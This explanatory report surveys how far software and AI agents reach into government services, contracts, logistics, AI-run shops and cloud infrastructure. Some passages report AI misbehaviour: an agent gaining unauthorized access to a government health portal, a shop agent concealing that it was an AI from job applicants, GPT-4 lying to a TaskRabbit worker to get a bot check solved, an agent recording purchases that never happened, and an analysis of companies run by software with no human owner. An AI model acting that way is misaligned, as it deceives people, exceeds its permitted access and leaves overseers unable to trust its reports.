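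When a borrower in England repays a mortgage, the lender's computer can message HM Land Registry's computer, which removes the mortgage from the land register without an official reviewing it. This decision is easy to automate because only the lender could object. German law allows a fully automatic administrative decision only if a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects, except in some cases, such as when a law authorizes the decision.

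In 2015, Australia's welfare agency began using software to compare benefit payments with tax records. The software averaged people's annual income as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully demanded more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from over 400,000 people before the government abandoned it.

No international survey measures how many government decisions are made automatically. The best-known ranking of digital government is the UN's E-Government Development Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the world average rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026, and that 151 of 194 countries are now in the high or very high groups. South Korea ranked first, Britain seventh, Estonia eighth and the United States thirteenth.

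Online services make up only a third of the UN's e-government index. UN DESA, the department that compiles the index, defines it in its *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) as the plain average of scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital, which includes education. Latvia's 2026 scores were 0.8648, 0.9524 and 0.8983, which average 0.9052, so its good networks raised its overall score above its score for services. On online services alone, Britain ranked 12th and the United States 18th, according to Trend's *Azerbaijan jumps 36 places to 38th in UN digital government ranking* (2026).

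*Электронное государство* (2026), a Russian-language article from Latvia, reports that only 27.4 percent of the government services assessed in the same survey are fully digital.

The EU's figures look far better. For *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues (2026) had "mystery shoppers" visit over 14,000 government websites in November 2025 and test 96 services. The EU scored 84.6 out of 100 on services for citizens and 88.6 on services for businesses, up from 79.4 and 85.4 two years earlier. Each score is the average of how well services work for a country's own residents and how well they work for people from other EU countries. For business services, these scores were 98.8 and 78.4, so a French owner could expect more trouble getting an environmental permit in another EU country than a local owner would.

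These scores don't really conflict with the UN's 27.4 percent, which covers far more countries and presumably excludes services with any offline step. The EU indicator measures the share of steps that people can do online, and it also gives credit for putting information online. The only two business services that were fully online for residents of every EU country involved reading about requirements and financing, with nothing to submit. The shoppers were people, so a high score doesn't show that a program could get past the login. OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* found that government data rarely moves between ministries, so paperwork may still slow down after submission.

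Use of online government services lags behind their availability. In 2025, 71.9 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used a public authority's website or app, according to Eurostat figures in 24 Chasa's *Само 36 % от българите ползват електронни административни услуги*, a Bulgarian news report. The share was 98 percent in Denmark and 24.1 percent in Romania.

Programs can also reach parts of government systems that nobody meant to open to them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It was one of several such incidents that year. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI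 did not report it until September 10.

### What makes an electronic act binding

A form or contract has legal force only if the law accepts the way someone signed it. In the US, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and similar state laws accept almost any method, including a typed name or a click, as long as the person intended to sign. But if the owner of the poster company later denies clicking "I agree", the landlord needs other evidence of the click, such as login records or emails.

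The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 distinguishes three kinds of electronic signature. A simple signature can be a typed name, and a court may not reject it just because it is electronic. An advanced signature must identify the signer, be made with something only the signer controls, and reveal any later change to the document. A qualified signature is an advanced one made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a government-supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity. Qualified signatures have the same legal effect as handwritten ones throughout the EU.

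The Estonian card makes qualified signatures. The owner's computer first calculates a hash of the document, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a word. The owner enters a PIN, and the chip signs the hash with a private key, much as a program signs a blockchain payment. Unlike a blockchain address, the card comes with a certificate with the owner's name, so the landlord knows who signed.

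EU law also provides for electronic seals, which belong to companies. A server can seal thousands of invoices with nobody present. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that a particular person agreed to it. An Estonian company's program could therefore seal the invoices, but a person would still have to sign the annual report.

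Some acts also need a witness or an official. A notary checks who is signing and whether they understand the document. Most US states now let notaries do this by video. Under a 2019 EU directive, member states must allow people to form certain companies entirely online, and may require them to appear in person only in particular cases, such as suspected identity fraud. Germany still requires a notary to form its standard private company, but has allowed the appointment to take place by video since 2022.

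In US federal courts, lawyers must normally file electronically, while people without a lawyer usually file on paper unless the court allows otherwise. A filing made through a lawyer's account under the lawyer's name counts as signed by that lawyer, and the judge can punish the lawyer if it is baseless. So a program could prepare and upload a claim, but a named person would be responsible for it. For small claims in the EU, van der Linden and colleagues scored online availability at 94.9 for a country's own residents, but they scored checking a case's progress at only 53.6 for people who had sued across a border.

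Property and family matters still require the most paper documents and attendance in person. HM Land Registry has accepted some electronic signatures on property transfers since 2020, but a witness must be physically present when someone signs a deed in England, even on a screen. An English will needs two witnesses in the signer's presence. E-SIGN's exclusions include wills, divorce papers and eviction notices. Registering to marry scored only 72.6 for online availability in the EU benchmark, well below any business service. Some of this is inertia, but a witness in the room can also notice that someone is signing under pressure, which a certificate can't show.

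### Who is bound when software signs

A contract made by a program generally binds the person or company using the program. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. If the poster company's program orders 10,000 sheets of paper instead of 1,000, the company normally owes the supplier for all 10,000.

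A case in Singapore tested whether trades made by software are binding when a fault leads to an absurd price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused its customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Programs on both sides had made the trades. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would agree to such a price. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that programs have no knowledge of their own, so the case depended on what B2C2's programmer had known or expected. He had not foreseen the fault, so Quoine lost.

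Companies have also failed to avoid liability by blaming the software itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal said the airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

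Company law can also require human directors. A UK company must have at least one, and every member of an Estonian company's management board must be human. A Delaware corporation also needs human directors, but a Delaware LLC doesn't need directors at all. Directors have duties to the company, and courts can fine them, ban them from the role or, for serious offenses, imprison them, none of which would deter a program. Directors may hand nearly all the daily decisions to software, but they remain liable.

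### A company under an algorithm's control

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way for software to run a company that has no owners. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), he argued that a legally enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. The founder sets up an LLC whose operating agreement, the contract that governs how it runs, requires the company to do whatever a certain program determines. The founder then transfers money to the company and withdraws, leaving no members (the owners of an LLC). The company can still own property and make contracts. The program would thus have many of the powers of a legal person, although the law would recognize only the company.

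The technique depends on how freely LLC law lets founders write their own rules. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, quotes Delaware's stated policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Bayern (2021) notes in *In the Company of Robots* that the technique works regardless of how intelligent the software is, so a script that pays the rent on the first of the month would do.

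LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has no members, often after 90 days. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that the memberless version fails for reasons of this kind, but he accepted another version of Bayern's that avoids the problem. The founder creates two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no human belongs to either.

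Bayern (2019) also questioned whether the number of members matters much, because an LLC might have thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so in practice never act. He added that states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so a company valid in one state could probably operate in others.

LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted that Bayern's method works and was alarmed by it. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest helps most. He also doubted that any government could ban them, because governments often can't tell who controls a company, and a company can re-register somewhere more lenient. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, replied from a Swiss law perspective and described Bayern's claim as applying only to certain US states.

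Utah and Idaho have since passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. These probably don't affect Bayern's method, which never asks for it.

The practical obstacles look more serious than the theoretical ones. The founder would have to name an individual to get a tax number and tell the IRS within 60 days if that individual changed. A bank would want to know who controlled the account, and might close it on learning that nobody did. The company could use cryptocurrency instead, but this would limit its choice of suppliers. No court is known to have ruled on such a company, and a judge might appoint someone to run it or order its dissolution.

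An owner can get most of the same effect by staying on as the sole member and never overruling the program. The company then has a tax number, a bank account and a lease, and the authorities have someone to contact when it breaks the law.

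## Buying goods, moving them and hiring people

The poster company's program can pay suppliers and file most of the company's paperwork. It can also order a box of paper in about a second, but getting the box from a warehouse to the printer takes a day or more, and several people handle it on the way.

### One box of paper

The program sends an online retailer a product code, a quantity and an address, through an API or by filling in the retailer's web page. The retailer's software checks the stock record, reserves a box, charges the company's card and chooses a warehouse that can meet the delivery date. No person takes part in these steps. The stock record only lists what the shelf should hold, so a worker may still find the shelf empty.

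Inside the warehouse, software assigns each item to a picker and schedules the pick. In an older building, a worker walks to the shelf, following directions on a handheld scanner. In many of Amazon's warehouses, a flat wheeled robot drives under a shelf unit and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots, mainly to carry things. Picking is harder to automate because items of many shapes lie jumbled together in the bins. Amazon said in May 2025 that Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item its warehouses stock, but the arm was then in use at only a few sites.

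Paper already comes in a box, so a machine can print and attach the label. A person packs most other goods into a bag or carton. Conveyors and scanners sort the parcels by destination, and people stack them in trailers and vans. Route-planning software sets the order of the driver's stops, and the driver carries the box to the door and photographs it. If the box had come from abroad, a program would also have filed a customs declaration. Somebody at the poster company then has to carry the box inside and load the printer.

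Software makes almost all the decisions about this parcel, and machines carry it nearly the whole distance. People do the rest, which is mostly gripping things and steering vehicles.

### How much people and businesses order online

Americans spent $340.2 billion online in the second quarter of 2026, or 17.1 percent of retail sales, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). An earlier Census Bureau table put the share at 16.0 percent for the first quarter of 2025. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reported nearly 18 percent for the third quarter of 2026, though part of the increase from the second quarter may come from revisions the bureau made in September.

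The official definition, which FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2025) reproduces, counts a sale as e-commerce if the buyer ordered, or agreed the price and terms, over the internet, by email or through a similar system. Presumably a person placed nearly all of these orders, so the figure doesn't measure how many orders programs place on their own, or how many they could place. If a supermarket sells the same milk in its aisles and on its website, most of the sales count as offline, although a program could have bought the milk. Some retailers, however, don't want programs as customers. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping agent from buying through customers' Amazon accounts.

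Online ordering can increase the amount of paid manual work. Supermarket shoppers take goods off the shelf and drive them home without pay, but when they order online, employees and couriers are paid to do it. Online orders reached 20.9 percent of US grocery spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to etailment's *US-Lebensmittel* (2026), a German report on a monthly survey by the research firm Brick Meets Click. Delivery accounted for three-quarters of the growth, while pickup orders grew much more slowly. Nearly 80 percent of delivery orders in the first quarter arrived the same day, which probably favors picking by hand in a nearby shop over a distant automated warehouse.

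Businesses have ordered from each other by computer for decades through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one company's program sends orders and invoices to another's in a standard format. A factory's stock program can reorder screws this way whenever the count falls below a set number. In the late 2010s, an annual US government survey found that electronic orders accounted for about two-thirds of manufacturers' shipments by value and about a third of wholesalers' sales. In 2023, online and EDI orders made up roughly a fifth of the turnover of EU businesses with ten or more staff, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The US and EU figures differ partly because the US survey counts orders in emails typed by hand and Eurostat doesn't. Eurostat's rule seems better for measuring software's reach, because a clerk often has to read such an email and enter the order.

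### One container

Suppose a furniture factory in Ohio orders a container of drawer runners from a supplier in Vietnam.

| Stage | What software does | What people and machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Requests space on a ship and can confirm it | Staff deal with problems, such as a full ship |
| Packing | Produces the packing list | People load the container, often with forklifts, and seal it |
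| Port of departure | Assigns a place in the yard and on the ship | Cranes lift the container, usually with an operator, and dockworkers secure it |
| Bill of lading | Fills in the details | If the buyer needs an original, someone usually prints, signs and couriers it |
| Sea crossing | Plans the route and holds the course | A crew of about 20 keeps watch and maintains the engines |
| Customs | Files the declaration and scores the risk | Officers examine a small share of containers |
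| Port of arrival | Books a time for the truck | Crane operators and dockworkers unload the ship |
| Road | Plans the route | A driver drives |
| Factory gate | Matches the delivery with the order | Staff check the seal, open the doors and unload |

Importers' agents in the US and the EU file nearly all their customs declarations electronically, and customs software selects the few shipments that officers will scan or open.

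The bill of lading has mostly stayed on paper. It is the shipping line's receipt for the goods, and in its traditional form it also gives whoever holds the original the right to collect them. A bank may keep it as security until the buyer pays. An electronic version therefore has to allow only one holder at a time, and the law has to recognize that person as the holder. English law, which governs much of world trade, has done so only since September 2023. The Digital Container Shipping Association, a group of large shipping lines, estimated that about 2 percent of bills of lading were electronic in 2022 and about 5 percent a year or two later. Its members have promised to reach 100 percent by 2030. Many shipments avoid the problem by using a sea waybill, which names the recipient, who can collect the goods without presenting an original.

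Port automation is also limited. The International Transport Forum counted 53 automated container terminals in 2021, with about 4 percent of the world's capacity, and found that they were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Even at automated terminals, people usually fit and remove the locks that hold stacked containers together. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that rules out full automation until 2030.

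The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the truck maker's request, it put an observer in the driver's seat, although the software kept driving. The US has around two million heavy-truck drivers. Starship's sidewalk robots had made about nine million deliveries worldwide by late 2025, and Zipline's drones had made about two million by early 2026. Together, these all-time totals equal roughly one delivery for every 2,000 parcels Americans receive in a single year. Someone still has to load a Starship robot, and the customer has to come out and take the food from it.

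Nobody publishes the share of goods that travel from seller to buyer without a person handling or driving them. For parcels and containers it must be close to zero, because nearly all of them need a person for at least one step, although software could place a large part of the orders. The share is higher if freight is measured by tonnage times distance. Pipelines carry roughly a fifth of American freight by that measure, and Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia for years. These goods are uniform and follow a fixed route, so they don't need to be gripped or steered.

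### Shops run by AI agents

An AI agent might be able to make all the decisions in a small business, with people doing only the physical work. Most public tests of this involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up.

In the first test, described in *Project Vend*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and could ask Andon Labs for people to restock the shop at an hourly rate. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell for $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money.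 Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, so the trial was a limited test of real purchasing.

In the second phase, newer models got a customer database, a record of what each item had cost and an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weekly losses became rare, according to the follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). A second agent designed and ordered T-shirts and stress balls, which often sold at a profit. But the shopkeeper could not pay suppliers, because the researchers wanted a person to check every purchase. It also nearly agreed to a fixed price for onions it would buy months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. In a separate installation, Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

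Andon Labs tested procurement separately in 2026, when about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent to obtain supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the agent refused to buy firearms and marijuana and wasn't fooled by a forged letter. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived in time.

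Agents did better when they only had to bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees bought and sold the employees' belongings for a week without anyone approving the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods themselves. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel simulated markets, some agents ran on a weaker model and got worse prices (one sold a broken bicycle for $38 that a stronger model sold for $65), but their owners rated the deals as equally fair.

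The largest trial is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. One of them also unlocks the door each morning. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

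In its first five months the shop took in about $20,000 and paid about $20,000 for the AI model, and it had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). That implies total spending of about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus the AI would come to $57,500, leaving almost nothing for stock and three employees' wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these costs separately, which would make the real loss larger. Entrepreneur had reported a month earlier that the shop was already down $62,000, so one of the two reports may have confused the money lost with the money left.

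The company's café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs on Google's Gemini, also struggled. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that before the café opened, the agent read the lease and listed the urgent tasks, including registering as a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. That title seems to overstate the café's early results. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that in its first weeks the café sold a little over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

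### Paying people to act

Software can often pay a person to move things it can't move itself. Uber and DoorDash let businesses request couriers through an API. The business's program sends the pickup and delivery addresses and receives a price, and a courier who accepts the job makes the trip. Print-on-demand firms accept image files through APIs too, so the poster company could give up its printer and rented room and have another firm print, pack and post every order.

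By hiring people, a program can get nearly anything done that people do for money. It can even hire a mechanic to replace the town's worn pump seal. Unlike a valve, which either opens or breaks down when it receives a valid command, a mechanic can be busy, ask for more money, want to know who is calling, or contact the police.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reported almost 600,000 registered workers, but Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counted just over 11,000 advertisements, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. One agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more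 beer when it was running low.

The site had plenty of willing people early on, but jobs could still go undone. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office, and nobody completed it. An agent has to choose among strangers and then check that the work was done, often from a photograph. The founders say on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator that agents now use the service to collect data and to help run a laundromat.

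Price matters more for recurring work. A PLC can start the town's pump ten times a day for almost nothing. Paying someone $30 a visit to do it would cost nearly $110,000 a year.

Some workers also doubt that the employer is real. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that the barista in Stockholm first took the agent's advertisement for an April Fool's joke. In San Francisco, Luna didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt recruitment, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, with researchers operating the website for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

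Some people will knowingly do harm for money, so suspicion doesn't always prevent it. In March 2024 men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The organizer had taken instructions over the messaging app Telegram from people linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A program could send similar messages and payments. The arsonists still had to go to the warehouse, and British courts jailed the organizer and several others.

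Employment law also limits hiring by AI agents. During Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent had no authority to employ anyone, but it offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard its fridge. Andon Labs itself employs the staff who work for the agent Luna, and it has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labor rules.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that its AI agent Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Luna had written a lateness policy and then lost track of it for weeks. Andon Labs had to prompt it to look up the policy, and it first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It recommended dismissal only after more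 prompting, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of a courier or other platform worker.

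## Communication networks and cloud services

Communication comes closer to full software reach than any other sector because nobody has to physically carry the messages. When the poster company's program emails a customer, it passes the text to a mail server. That server uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses, to find the computer that receives the customer's mail. The receiving server checks whether the sender's domain authorized the message, scores it for spam and files it, usually within seconds.

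Programs can also send texts and make phone calls through the APIs of firms such as Twilio, and they can post to many social networks the same way. To advertise, a program sets a budget and describes an audience, and software auctions the ad space each time someone opens a page.

As with banks, people are needed mainly to open the accounts. US mobile carriers make businesses register before they text customers through an API, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent. Neither rule requires anyone to approve individual messages.

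Software increasingly runs the networks too, although crews still put up the masts. In NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026), the wireless expert Sanjoy Paul says that a "completely hardware-dependent network" has become a completely software-dependent one. Operators can add services more easily, but he thinks reliability has suffered. Another academic told NPR that a modern 5G network consists of hundreds of cloud services.

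### Automated traffic

Programs now send a large share of internet traffic, though estimates depend on what the publisher counts. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 53 percent of web traffic in 2025 to automated programs, or bots, up from 51 percent in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026), the report classes most bots as malicious, but legitimate and malicious bots are hard to tell apart because they work in similar ways. Imperva, which is owned by the French group Thales, sells protection against bad bots, so it benefits from a high count.

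Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites and sells tools for blocking bots. On June 3, 2026, its chief executive said that bots made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026). He had expected bots to overtake people in 2027. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* (2025) cited Cloudflare figures showing that people made 43.5 percent of page requests in 2025. If the two counts used the same method, bots were already ahead that year and their share has barely grown since.

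Bots make up a much smaller share of all web requests than of page requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare data, puts their share of all requests at 35.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier. Their share of page requests is probably higher because a person's browser fetches many images and scripts with each page, while a bot may take only the text. The page count also leaves out video, mobile apps, games and email, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*.

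AI bot traffic is growing quickly from a small base. Akamai (2025), which sells security services, reported that it rose 300 percent in a year. Cloudflare (2025) put AI bots at 4.2 percent of page requests, not counting Googlebot. Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI training, made another 4.5 percent. Most of these bots' requests only read pages, as when a crawler copies a shop's price list without buying anything.

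Traffic between programs is harder to isolate. In early 2024, Cloudflare reported that API calls made up 57 percent of the dynamic traffic it handled (responses generated for each request), and Imperva reported that they made up 71 percent of web traffic. Both figures include calls from phone apps, many of which are triggered by a person tapping the screen.

### Renting computers by API

Cloud computing lets a program obtain computers by sending an API request that specifies a type of machine, a region and a quantity. The provider's software finds physical servers with room and starts virtual machines on them. A virtual machine is a portion of a server that behaves like a complete computer. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon Web Services, describes two of the programs that do this. One checks every physical server every few minutes and allows new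 virtual machines only on those it has a current connection to. The other sends each new virtual machine its network settings.

Three companies dominate the cloud infrastructure market. Amazon had 29 percent of the $107 billion spent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their combined share had risen by about one percentage point a year. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts it at 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure may cover a narrower market, since the three companies have higher shares in Synergy's figures for public cloud services alone.

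Many organizations still run their own computers. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36 percent of all computing workloads ran on cloud services in 2025, and another 36 percent ran on companies' own premises. If the three largest cloud providers' share of cloud workloads matches their share of cloud spending, they run between a fifth and a quarter of all workloads.

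Cloud computing still needs physical work. Construction crews and electricians take a year or more to build a large data center, and technicians replace parts as they fail. Backblaze, a storage company, reported that 1.57 percent of its hard drives failed in 2024. At that rate, a site with 100,000 drives would lose about four a day. Software can restore the lost data from copies on other drives, but a technician has to replace the failed drive.

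Undersea cables also need people to repair them. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly caused by fishing and anchors. Software can reroute the traffic if there is spare capacity, but a ship's crew has to lift the broken ends and splice the fibers.

Cloud services can also go down when power or cooling fails. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) lists a disruption of about 22 hours in a Microsoft cloud region in May 2026, after lightning disturbed the cooling systems' power supply and rising temperatures forced shutdowns. In October, a power fault at a Google data center in London interrupted card payments at the fintech company Revolut across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

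### What stopped when software failed

Large outages are natural experiments on dependence, because they remove one piece of software and leave almost everything else in place.

| Outage | What failed | Physical services affected | Duration | Machines needing a person on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software on Windows computers | Flights, surgeries, emergency call centers | Hours to more than five days | Unknown share of 8.5 million |
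| Amazon, October 2025 | Address records for a database service | Some connected home devices | About 14.5 hours | None reported by Amazon |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Software that keeps the network's clocks in step | Regional trains, shop payments | About 11.5 hours | Unknown |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Gateway servers for email and other services | Possible delays to prescriptions | Almost 24 hours | Unknown |
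| US air traffic network, November 2026 | Network overload after a router replacement | Flights nationwide | Four-hour ground stop | Unknown |

The CrowdStrike outage needed by far the most manual work to fix. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives new instructions for detecting threats. Adam Meyers told Congress on the company's behalf that the computers crashed because one set of instructions contained an extra input for which the software had no rule (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

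CrowdStrike withdrew the instructions after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction. Someone usually had to start each one in a repair mode and delete a file. Meyers said automated methods were available from July 22, three days later, and that about 99 percent of the affected type of software was running again by July 29. Nobody has published a count of the computers that people repaired in person.

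Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025). Delta's chief executive said staff had to reboot 40,000 servers by hand. Delta was in a dispute with CrowdStrike over the losses, which gave it a reason to stress the damage.

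Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals by checking from outside whether their online services responded. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but 7.8 percent took more than two days. The method couldn't show whether staff worked around the fault or whether any patient came to harm.

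*CrowdStrike* (2024), by the German trade association Bitkom and the federal cybersecurity office BSI, surveyed a non-representative sample of just over 300 firms in Germany affected by the CrowdStrike outage. Nearly half had to stop work, for ten hours on average. According to Techzine, organizations with at least 2,000 employees spent an average of 1,394 hours recovering, compared with 15 hours for firms with fewer than 20 employees.

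Amazon's outage began when two copies of a program that updates DNS records interfered with each other. One copy, running late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database service DynamoDB with no address. The program couldn't repair the fault, so engineers fixed it manually in under three hours.

But by then, the system that starts new virtual machines had lost touch with many physical servers. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out and had to be queued again. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and new machines didn't start normally until late the next morning. Virtual machines already running stayed up. Some customers elsewhere in the world couldn't sign in, because signing in relied partly on the failed region in Virginia. Devices such as Amazon's Ring doorbells also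 stopped responding to their owners' phones.

Remote repair requires a working connection to the broken equipment. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet, and cut off the tools its engineers would have used to fix the problem. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers, where physical security slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

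Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, had a national telephone outage that began at about 4:30 a.m. Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage* reports that the company traced the outage to the equipment that synchronizes time across its network, and that payment terminals were also disrupted. According to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'* (2026), regional trains stopped, and 333 welfare checks were prompted by emergency calls that couldn't get through. Some customers had to restart their phones.

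In November 2026 Microsoft's email failed for almost a full day. A defect introduced in July had caused no harm until extra traffic reached a group of gateway servers that was already short of capacity. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers recovered the servers in groups and that each server needed five steps, including two restarts.

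Before Microsoft's outage was over, a router replacement overloaded a network of the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency held flights on the ground for four hours, and airlines canceled more than 9,000 flights, according to Jagran Josh's *Apple, Microsoft, Banks and Airlines Hit By Tech Outages* (2026). Microsoft's outage lasted about six times as long and reached 74 countries and territories, but had much less physical effect. IndiGo and Air India lost email but kept flying, and British police forces that couldn't receive online crime reports asked people to phone. Air traffic control evidently had no substitute for its network that could safely handle normal traffic.

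### Dependence and command

Outsiders can't necessarily control a service just because it depends on software. Australian trains stopped when the phone network failed, but a working phone network doesn't let a caller drive a train. People ordered the ground stop because they judged it unsafe to let flights continue. CrowdStrike's update did show reach, since one company changed millions of computers almost at once, but their owners had installed its software and allowed it to send updates.

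Software can also control a service that would keep running without it. For example, Tehama's cloud-controlled wells would keep pumping through an outage, so an outage would not show that software can reach them.

Companies also differ in how long they can work without the internet. In a Bitkom survey reported in heise online's *Internet outage*, German companies expected to keep working for an average of 20 hours without it, while 21 percent expected to stop at once. These are managers' estimates, and presumably few of them have been tested.

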